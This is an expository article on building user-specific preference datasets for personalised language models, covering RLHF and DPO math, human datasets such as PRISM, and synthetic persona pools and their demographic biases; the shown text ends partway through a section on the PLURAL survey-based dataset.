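# Building user-specific preference datasets for personalized language models: generated personas, simulated users and their limits

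## What a user-specific preference dataset contains

A language model is a program that writes text by computing, at each step, how probable every possible next piece is. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard RLHF produces one model for everybody because it trains on all raters' choices together. A personalised model should answer differently for different people, so its training data must identify who made each choice, by name or at least by number.

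A user-specific preference dataset records individual users' choices between responses. Collecting these choices from real people is slow and costs money, so researchers also generate them by describing imaginary people and having a language model choose for them. Human and synthetic datasets have the same format, and the same training methods apply to both.

### The record

The basic unit is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. An ordinary preference dataset is a list of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, define the personalised version by adding a fourth entry:

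$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i,\; y_i^+,\; y_i^-,\; u_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

The entry $u_i$ represents the user with an identifier, which may be just a number, and optionally some text, such as demographic facts or the user's own description of their tastes. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) requires only the identifier. One of its synthetic users is a 30-year-old man from California who is family-oriented and likes to travel. For the prompt "What should I do this weekend?", he prefers the answer that suggests taking the kids to the museum and rejects the one that suggests a bar crawl. Another user's record could contain the same prompt and answers with the opposite preference, and both records would be correct.

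The fourth entry takes little space to store, yet many public datasets lack it. For HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and picked the better of two candidate answers at each turn (*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, 2026). It contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). That average of nearly 1,500 choices per person is more than enough to study individual taste, but the published data do not show which choices came from the same annotator.

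### From choices to a trained model

Most preference training rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

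Equal rewards give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better answer 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) warn that comparisons carry no information about the scale of the rewards, and that the learned scales can differ widely between users.

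A reward model is a program that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the program to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over the dataset. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 3.05. In the classic procedure a second stage follows, in which reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. A penalty, whose weight is a number $\beta$, keeps the model's probabilities close to those it started with, since the reward model is reliable only for the kind of text it has seen.

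Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the second stage. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, the best model under the penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the language model alone:

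$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

again averaged over all pairs. At the start $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both logarithms are zero, and every pair costs $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Each training step then raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

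### What pooling does to individuals

None of these formulas contains $u$. Suppose three users see the same prompt with a short and a long answer. Two of them always prefer the short answer and the third always prefers the long one. Write $d$ for the reward of the short answer minus the reward of the long one. A pooled reward model minimises

$$-2\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$$

and the minimum lies where $\sigma(d) = 2/3$, that is, at $d = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The pooled model therefore gives the short answer a probability of 2/3. No user in the group has that preference. Used to rank the two answers, the model puts the short one first for everybody, so it is right every time for two users and wrong every time for the third.

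Training a language model on the pooled choices makes the imbalance worse. By the formula for the best model, a reward gap of $\ln 2$ multiplies the odds of the short answer by $2^{1/\beta}$, which is 1,024 at $\beta = 0.1$. A model that began by writing short and long answers equally often would then write the long one about once in a thousand times, although a third of its users want it.

Li and colleagues proved the general result that when several people have judged the same pair, the pooled model's probability for an answer equals the share of them who chose it. They also showed that this probability is always further from the smaller group's true preference than from the larger group's. In the example, it is 1/3 away from the majority's preference and 2/3 away from the minority's. With nine users against one, the distances would be 0.1 and 0.9. The exact shares require repeated judgments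 of identical pairs, which are rare in real data, so in practice the model averages across similar prompts.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the choice but never reaches the reward model. They proved that when there are more than two answers, Bradley-Terry training on unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The ranking doesn't reflect how much a choice matters to each person. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant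 less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need it.

Some of this averaging is harmless. Li and colleagues grant that uniform preferences are a fair assumption for factual accuracy and safety. Not every disagreement in the data reflects a difference between people, either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are not ground truth, since raters judge under time pressure and may reward confidence in a wrong answer. People also contradict themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same answer pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but such inconsistency makes pooled data hard to interpret. A pooled probability of 2/3 could come from two users who firmly prefer one answer and a third who firmly prefers the other, or from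 three users who each choose the first answer two-thirds of the time. A researcher can tell these cases apart if the data include user identifiers and several choices from each person. In the first case, a model that takes $u$ as an input can then fit a positive gap for the first two users and a negative one for the third.

### PRISM, the human reference point

The best-known human dataset with such identifiers is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected it between 22 November and 22 December 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, whom they recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific. Samples of about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world the researchers ran 33 country studies,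 balanced by gender where possible.

Each participant first filled in a survey with demographic questions, a short account of their values and a description, in their own words, of how an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to the participant and two on something controversial in their community. The participant typed an opening message and received up to four answers, each from a different model out of a pool of 21. They rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, giving two alternative answers at each turn, and the participant rated those too. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371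 scored answers.

Scores convert easily into preference pairs. Four answers with scores of 80, 55, 55 and 20 give five pairs, since the tie yields none. For later turns, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses the conversation so far as the prompt, keeping the user's messages and the best-rated answer from each earlier turn. The scores also show how much higher the user rated one answer than another, though Kirk and colleagues warn that such ratings are noisy and hard to compare between people.

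The data support the case for personalisation. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three other models picked at random. Preferences also differed among people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists. But 99% of the text is in English, and the participants skew white, Western and educated. Zhang and colleagues count a median of 19 comparisons per participant, which is little data for learning one person's preferences.

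Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Pay for the whole dataset was roughly £15,750, before platform fees and staff time, or 58 pence for each message whose answers participants rated. At one pair per message, a million pairs would cost about £580,000 in pay alone. Singh and colleagues used publicly available language models to generate over a million synthetic preferences because, they say, collecting data from people is difficult and slow.

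A bigger obstacle than money is that PRISM's ratings apply to particular answers by models from 2023. Nobody in the dataset has rated a new model's answers. A reward model trained on the ratings can predict what a participant would have thought of them, but only the participant can confirm the prediction. To test newly trained models two years later in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to recruit the original participants again, and 530 of the 1,500 took part.

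### Larger human collections

PRISM was the largest human dataset of its type until Zhang and colleagues at Meta built Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly where people disagree. However, annotators picked only the best of four answers, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this leaves the order of the other three unknown.

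For the HUMAINE dataset, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in Britain and America talked to two models side by side and judged them on five scales. They made 119,890 judgments, which is about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per person. That is too few to learn what an individual likes, but enough to show that age divides people more than ethnicity or politics does. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average.

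| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | about 1,470 on average, not separable |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | median 19 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | median 67 |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | about 24,000 | about 1 on average |

Adding more people and comparisons to a dataset does not help if the answers being compared are too alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found wide differences in the values they wanted answers to express, but 21 language models, answering in English, covered only 41% of those preferences. They then took PRISM's opening prompts, had a language model judge which answer better fitted a given value, and trained models on the resulting pairs. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat the same models before fine-tuning barely more often than chance. When a single model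 instead wrote four answers at once and was told to represent diverse values, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. The same judge labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment measures what models can learn from a dataset, not whether people would be happier with the answers.

### Four choices

In PRISM, the participant is the user, writes the prompt and chooses between the answers. Only the answers come from elsewhere. A synthetic method has no participant, so its designers have to decide how to supply the user, the prompt, the answers and the choice between them.

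Anyone building a user-specific preference dataset must choose the users, the questions, the answers to compare, and who decides between them. A user is usually represented by a persona, a written description of the person a language model should answer for, but can also be represented by a formula that scores answers. Some datasets take their questions from real people, as the synthetic dataset PERSONA does with prompts from PRISM. The choice of answers matters because a preference appears in the data only if some pair of answers tests it. The decision between answers is usually made by a language model that reads the persona and picks for that person.

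Each user's earlier choices constrain the later ones. Singh and colleagues begin with a persona that states little more than age, gender and place. They have a model write answers from several distinct viewpoints and ask which one the persona would prefer. Often the description is not enough to decide, as when a 22-year-old woman who enjoys local festivals has to choose between two routes into digital marketing. The pipeline then adds a detail to the persona, such as a liking for hands-on experience, and uses the longer description for the next question to keep her choices consistent.

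## Growing a persona pool from a few written examples

Writing thousands of personas by hand to serve as users in a synthetic dataset would take too long, so researchers often write a few, show some of them to a language model and have it write more. This loop is called self-generation. *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction* (Wu, Fung and colleagues, 2024) used it to create the simulated users of ALOE, a project that trains models to work out a user's tastes during a conversation.

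Wu and colleagues found that existing persona collections had too little detail to guide a long conversation. They also wanted to control a simulated user's topics and style separately, so they built a pool of profiles and a pool of personalities, and combined one of each to make a persona. The profile contains facts such as age, job, family and hobbies, which determine the topics, and the personality contains traits such as shyness or compassion, which determine the style.

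### The loop

For profiles, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The researchers write 20 profiles by hand. These seeds form the first pool.
2. A program draws five profiles at random from the pool and puts them into a prompt as examples.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes 20 new profiles.
4. The program compares each new profile with every profile in the pool. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.6, it discards the new profile. Otherwise it adds the profile to the pool.
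5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until few new profiles survive.

The profile prompt specifies eight to ten distinct facts per profile that might come up in everyday conversation, and excludes personality traits. The personality prompt excludes jobs and family. Both instruct GPT-4o to write diverse descriptions and avoid similar ones. The similarity check is needed because this instruction alone isn't reliable. Wu and colleagues adapted the loop from Self-Instruct, a 2022 method for generating training instructions.

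To measure similarity, the program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers from a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. For a new profile $c$ and a pool $P$, the rule is to discard $c$ if

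$$\max_{p \in P} \cos(c, p) > 0.6$$

The following example uses invented profiles and scores. Candidate A is a hospital pharmacist in Denver who has two daughters, bakes, and sings in a church choir. Candidate B is a recently divorced wedding photographer who keeps bees.

| Profile already in the pool | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse in Denver, two teenage sons, bakes bread, sings in a choir | 0.74 | 0.41 |
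| Retired bus driver, widower, fishes with his grandson | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Physics student, shares a flat, plays bass in a band | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| **Highest** | **0.74** | **0.44** |
| **Decision** | discard | add |

Candidate A's average similarity is only 0.44, but the rule uses the maximum similarity, so one close match is enough to exclude it. Candidate B joins the pool, and later candidates must differ from it too, so a second beekeeping photographer would probably be rejected.

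Each accepted profile makes it harder for the next one to get in, so the pool eventually stops growing. Wu and colleagues ended with 330 profiles and 71 personalities. Growing from 20 profiles to 330 at 20 per round would take at least 16 rounds, and more in practice because the filter discards some of each batch. The personality pool probably stopped growing sooner because descriptions of character traits alone draw on a smaller vocabulary. Both totals depend on the filter's threshold and the embedding model, so they don't estimate how many kinds of people there are.

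The researchers' handwritten examples lose influence as the pool grows. In the first round, all five examples given to GPT-4o are handwritten. By the time the pool contains 330 profiles, only 6% are handwritten, which works out to an average of 0.3 in a draw of five. In the later rounds, GPT-4o mostly imitates profiles it generated earlier.

### Random pairing

Wu and colleagues made 3,310 personas by randomly combining 330 profiles with 71 personalities. By our calculation, they used about 14% of the 23,430 possible pairings, with each profile appearing in about 10 personas on average and each personality in about 47.

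Pairing turns 401 short texts into 3,310 users, but these users share only 71 personalities, which limits their variety. The sharing also complicates testing, because if a researcher set aside some personas at random to test a trained model, their personality descriptions would almost certainly appear in the training data too. Wu and colleagues had annotators check that the personas in their 100 test cases differed sufficiently from those in training.

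Random pairing also makes circumstances and temperament statistically independent:

$$P(\text{profile}, \text{personality}) = P(\text{profile}) \times P(\text{personality})$$

If 20 of the 71 personalities are shy, random pairing will make about 28% of the pool's nightclub promoters shy, and about 28% of its archivists. In real populations, personality is correlated with other characteristics. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which women scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, and religious people scored lower on psychoticism, a trait that covers aggression and antisocial behaviour. Random pairing erases all such links, whether they arise because temperament leads people into certain lives or because those lives change them.

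The procedure could pair a profile of a father of three with a personality text that begins "She is warm and talkative". The prompt that has a language model play the user therefore includes an instruction to ignore the gender pronouns in the personality text and use those that fit the profile.

Independent traits have an advantage for ALOE, which aims to teach models to learn about users from what they write. If job and temperament are unrelated in the training data, a model can't guess a user's temperament from their job. However, the same data can't teach a model the real correlations between traits, and some of the combinations are implausible. Amidei and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that language models write less faithfully for a persona whose traits rarely occur together in real people.

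An alternative is to specify the dependencies between attributes explicitly. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records. The synthetic part is generated by sampling attributes according to such dependencies and to rules about which values are compatible. This prevents absurd combinations, but somebody has to know the dependencies, and a mistake in one affects every record that uses it.

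### Different wording, same population

The filter in step 4 rejects any profile written by GPT-4o that is too similar to one already in the pool. It checks only pairs of texts, not the pool as a whole, and the program has no information about any real population to compare the pool with.

Suppose a language model writes 19 profiles of city professionals for every profile of a farm worker. The filter will keep accepting professionals as long as their hobbies and families differ enough. It can only remove profiles, so people the model never describes stay out of the pool no matter how many rounds the loop runs.

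The filter can even make proportions less realistic, because many people lead similar lives and a representative sample should reflect that. A sample of 330 adults from a rich country would include quite a few retired couples who garden and look after grandchildren. The filter would keep one or two of them and fill the remaining places with more unusual people.

The filter also ignores what people prefer. Two profiles that are identical except that one person is a vegan and the other a keen hunter could easily score above 0.6, although the two would want very different dinner suggestions. A dentist in Lyon and a lorry driver in Ohio could easily pass the filter even if both like short, blunt answers. Including both adds little to a preference dataset if its answers differ in brevity.

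### PersonaHub and its occupations

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, objected to generating data from seeds, arguing that its variety comes mainly from the seeds and is hard to extend beyond them. Their alternative, PersonaHub, starts from web pages.

Ge and colleagues gave a language model texts from RedPajama v2, a large public collection of web pages, and asked who would likely read, write, like or dislike each one. The model inferred a paediatric nurse from a clinical guideline on injections for children, and a fan of online battle games from a poll about mobile games. More detailed texts produced more specific personas.

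This method misses people who are barely visible online, such as a child or a beggar. To reach them, the researchers asked the model who has a close relationship with each persona, and repeated the question for six rounds. The nurse leads to a chronically ill child in her care, and a shelter worker leads to a beggar. However, personas found this way are derived from other people's jobs, and a child described as a nurse's patient represents only one kind of child.

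Ge and colleagues then removed near-duplicates by comparing words and then embeddings, both with a threshold of 0.9. This left 1,015,863,523 personas, usually one or two sentences long. The threshold is much looser than ALOE's, although the two projects may have used different embedding models, whose scores aren't directly comparable. Ge and colleagues suggest a stricter cutoff, such as 0.5, for anyone who needs a million varied personas instead of a billion.

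They also tested whether different personas lead to different output. They took pairs of personas with a known similarity and had a model write a maths problem for each. More similar personas led to more similar problems, but the problems differed more than the personas did. At a persona similarity of 0.9, most of the resulting problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. This is good evidence that the collection helps to produce varied maths problems, but the test did not measure whether its personas would choose different answers to the same question.

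A billion personas is about 13% of the world's population, but the match is only in number. The collection reflects what people publish on the web. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, noticed that its personas were heavily skewed towards a subset of occupations, though they give no figures. They were building a benchmark of users whose preferences depend on context and needed a more even spread, so they sampled from PersonaHub in stages:

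1. They counted every word in the descriptions, sorted the words by frequency and picked out by hand 115 common ones that name distinct occupations.
2. They drew different occupation words from this list and, for each, a random PersonaHub description containing it.
3. They added a career level, two personality traits, two personal values and a decision-making style, sampling so that each option appeared about equally often.
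4. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, turn each combination into a six-sentence description with a name, a background and typical behaviour.

The result was 252 personas. One of them is Sarah Chen, a 24-year-old junior accountant who has recently taken up astronomy.

Drawing the occupation first removes the skew among the 115 occupations on the list, so a job with a million descriptions in PersonaHub is no more likely to appear than one with ten thousand. Occupations too rare to make the list are still missing, and equal shares are no closer to a real workforce, in which shop assistants far outnumber astronomers. This would matter for a claim about what users in general prefer, but it hardly matters for a benchmark, which needs varied test cases. CUPID's traits are independent of occupation, as in ALOE, but in CUPID a language model writes the whole description at once and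 can make the parts fit together.

### Bias in the personas models write

When a language model does fit the parts together, it relies on patterns from its training. To measure how strong these patterns are, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, used a request much like ALOE's. They asked 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral for "20 diverse user profiles" at a time, each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They collected 10,000 different profiles from each model.

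For every pairing of an identity attribute with a social one, such as gender with occupation, they calculated Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(k-1,\, r-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of profiles, $k$ and $r$ are the numbers of categories in the two attributes, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the observed combinations are from those expected if the attributes were independent. For gender and job, $V$ would be 0 if men and women had the same mix of jobs, and 1 if they had no jobs in common. The researchers then rescaled the values so that pairs of attributes with different numbers of categories are comparable. Rescaled scores from 0.66 to 1 count as high, and scores above 1 as very high.

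GPT-4o had the lowest average of the 12 models, at 0.678, still in the high range. Its score for gender and interests was 1.006. The later GPT-5 averaged 0.950. In nearly all the models, lesbian, gay and bisexual personas clustered in creative and design jobs, and few were engineers. These patterns appeared even though the prompt included the word "diverse" and Cao and colleagues removed duplicates before calculating the scores. A pool of distinct profiles can therefore still follow a small number of stereotypes.

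The measure is limited because it uses only the generated profiles. Gender and ethnicity are related to occupation in real life too, so a realistic pool wouldn't score 0. A high score means that a model's personas follow strong patterns, but it doesn't measure how much stronger those patterns are than the real ones. ALOE's pool probably errs in both directions, with associations that are too strong among the facts within a profile and none between profile and personality.

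Amidei and colleagues tested what happens when a model has to infer a person's circumstances from their temperament. They started with 826 completed personality questionnaires of 24 yes-or-no questions each. GPT-4o had filled these in during an earlier study, simulating respondents modelled on a group of young people, 79% of whom were women. Five language models then read each set of answers and described a person who might have given them, including age, gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Each model did this ten times for every questionnaire.

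In a second experiment, the researchers changed the answers to give every respondent the highest possible psychoticism score, and generated five more populations per model. The table gives average shares from both experiments.

| Model | Women | White | Conservative | Non-binary | Non-binary at maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 99.0% | 0.1% | 29.2% | 88.8% |
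| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 62.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 32.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 99.1% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

All five models were given the same answers, yet the share of women among their personas ranged from none to nine in ten. Questionnaire answers contain only weak clues to gender, so most of this spread must come from the models' defaults. Some defaults were similar across the models, with average ages between 28 and 32 and most personas living in large American cities. None of the populations contained a Muslim or a Jew, and Black people made up less than 1% of each.

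The personality scores, by contrast, stayed close to the originals when the personas filled in the same questionnaire. For GPT-4o's personas, average neuroticism was 3.06 out of 6, compared with 3.08 in the input. A developer who checked only these scores would conclude that the method works.

Some of the shifts in the manipulated populations match findings about real people. Setting neuroticism to its maximum raised the share of women among GPT-4o's personas from 25.7% to 29.5%. But when given answers that suggest aggression and disregard for others, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described almost every persona as non-binary (last column of the table), an association that Amidei and colleagues could not find in the research literature. Random pairing would at least have avoided that. All five models date from 2024, so the exact shares probably don't hold for current ones. Still, the rise in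 Cao and colleagues' scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

For a preference dataset, the important question is whether slanted descriptions lead to slanted choices. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, investigated this with about a million personas of Americans, written by six openly available models. They compared four types of persona, each with more model-written content than the last:

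- **Census fields only:** age, sex, race and state, sampled from official data without a language model.
- **Objective details:** a model adds facts such as income and occupation, choosing from fixed lists.
- **Subjective details:** the model also adds political affiliation, leisure interests and the like in its own words.
- **Free description:** the model writes a portrait from the census fields with no template.

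A language model then answered questions as each persona. In simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, the plain census personas came closest to the real results. The more text a model had added, the further left the vote moved. With Llama 3.1 70B as both the writer and the voter, the personas with the most model-written content gave every state to the Democratic candidate in 2024, although the Republican won the actual election. The drift persisted when each model voted as personas written by the others. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead.

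The voting model and the question stay the same across the four types, so the added text must cause the shift. An analysis of the wording found that the longer descriptions were more positive, often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. This could explain the shift, because people with strong social ties and no money worries may well vote differently from the general population.

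The effect extended beyond politics. As the share of model-written text grew, personas increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, a degree in the humanities to one in science or engineering, and the musical *La La Land* to the action film *Transformers*. Li, Chen and colleagues had no real people's answers to compare these with, so they could not tell which personas were most accurate. They did have real answers to 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys. Agreement with those answers again varied with the type of persona, more on some topics than on others.

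Choosing between two films on a persona's behalf is the same task as labelling a preference pair. If a model's descriptions make the personas in a pool favour one kind of answer, the labels will be skewed the same way. Adding more personas from the same source will not correct this.

*DeepPersona* (2025), by contrast, attributes the weakness of synthetic personas to shallow descriptions and has a language model write much more detailed ones in a two-stage process. Simulated citizens of various countries built this way deviated 17% less from real personality data than those a language model simulated without the system, which still leaves 83% of the original error. The improvement was also in personality scores, the part that models already reproduced well in Amidei and colleagues' experiment.

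## Drawing personas from census records and surveys

When a language model invents a persona pool, its training determines how many of the simulated users are women, farmers or conservatives. Several projects instead base part of each persona on data about real people, such as census records, survey answers or social media posts. This data can correct the pool's proportions, but it is harder to show that it also makes the personas' choices between answers more realistic.

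### PERSONA: facts from the census, tastes from GPT-4

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 simulated Americans as a fixed test population for methods of personalising language models. They started from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau questionnaire. The bureau publishes summary tables, which usually show only a few attributes at a time, and a sample of individual people's anonymised answers, known as microdata. A microdata record contains one person's age, job, income and marital status together, so it preserves links between attributes that random pairing breaks.

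The build has four steps:

1. A program samples demographic attributes from the microdata.
2. GPT-4 reads the resulting profile and rejects it if the attributes contradict each other, as when someone under 18 earns hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. It rejected about 8.5% of profiles, and the program drew replacements.
3. The program adds scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and picks some values, quirks and mannerisms from a list.
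4. GPT-4 writes the open-ended parts of the persona, working from a selection of broad categories such as lifestyle.

| Source | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Census microdata | Age, sex, race, education, occupation, income, household, place of birth, health insurance and similar facts |
| Published frequencies from a personality questionnaire | Big Five scores |
| A list that the researchers put together by hand | Core values, quirks, mannerisms |
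| GPT-4 | Lifestyle and other open-ended traits |

Of the 33 attributes in a full profile, 25 are the kind the census survey records. The survey has no questions on ideology, party or religion, so those must come from the later steps. PERSONA's prompts are mostly controversial questions from PRISM, for which a user's politics and religion probably matter more than their health insurance.

The 8.5% is puzzling, because a real person's complete record can't contradict itself. Either the program mixed attributes from different records, or GPT-4 rejected the records of real people with unusual lives. Rejecting those records would remove some of the rare combinations of attributes that microdata preserve.

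One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, with an income of $178,900. Her liberal politics, gardening and habit of gesturing as she speaks come from outside the census. Another is a ten-year-old girl in third grade who is "Too young to have political views". A pool of personas that matches the census includes children, so it may not match the people who use chatbots.

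### Nemotron-Personas-USA: people generated from tables

The chip maker NVIDIA, which also trains the Nemotron language models, has released a much larger pool. Its *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains six million personas that are aligned with census and labour statistics and cover more than 560 occupations. The American dataset has one million rows in the listing for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* collection, one for each simulated person, so each person has about six persona descriptions.

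NVIDIA generates the demographic facts with a probabilistic graphical model, which specifies which attributes depend directly on which others. If the attributes are $x_1$ to $x_k$, the probability of a complete person is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i\big)$$

where the parents of an attribute are those that it depends on directly. To generate a person, the program might draw an age, then an education level given that age, then an occupation given that education. This requires only tables, so it also works where no individual records are available, and the program can generate any number of people.

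The model leaves out any link between traits that its designers didn't specify. If occupation depended only on education, a 23-year-old with a law degree would be as likely to be a judge as a 60-year-old with the same degree. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the American model covers "selected" joint distributions from census tables, so some links may be missing.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found that personas in NVIDIA's Korean dataset could match official statistics on single attributes without matching how those attributes combine in the real population. However, *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that Bae tested combinations that the dataset's documentation already describes as independent. The audit therefore confirms a weakness the developers had disclosed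 and provides little information about the links between attributes that the model does include.

Nemotron-Personas assigns personality independently of demographics. According to NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, the program draws a score for each Big Five trait from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. About 38% of personas therefore count as average on any given trait and about 7% as very high, among teenagers and pensioners alike. In real populations, personality changes with age. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, consider these age trends consistent enough across countries to test simulated populations against them.

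A language model then uses the demographic facts and the personality description to write the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. Another call produces nine short portraits, including one on food, one on travel and one on the arts. These model-written fields are the most useful ones for a preference dataset. The prompt tells the model to avoid stereotypes, but that may not be enough, since model-written text skewed the votes of census-based personas in Li, Chen and colleagues' election experiment.

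NVIDIA uses the personas to train its own models. In one exercise, a language model plays a user with a given persona and asks another model for help with a task that requires software tools. This exercise mainly requires a wide variety of requests, which a pool of personas can provide even if the tastes it describes are inaccurate.

### PLURAL: real answers as the starting point

Unlike census records, survey answers include people's opinions. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, and dropped those about facts and personal habits. They then sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching national proportions for sex, age and education.

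For each respondent and question group, a language model received the person's demographic details and the survey questions and answers. It wrote five requests for advice, each with one reply that fit the respondent's views and one that contradicted them. A second prompt expanded the replies to a typical chatbot length. In one pair, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply advises against it. The paper reports roughly 500,000 pairs in total, although five for each respondent and question group would make 410,000.

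The preferred answer therefore follows a position that a real person took, whereas in PERSONA, GPT-4 infers the preference from a description. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers.

They also ran their procedure on PersonaHub's personas from India to find out whether the real answers matter. They used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 5,000 pairs from each source.

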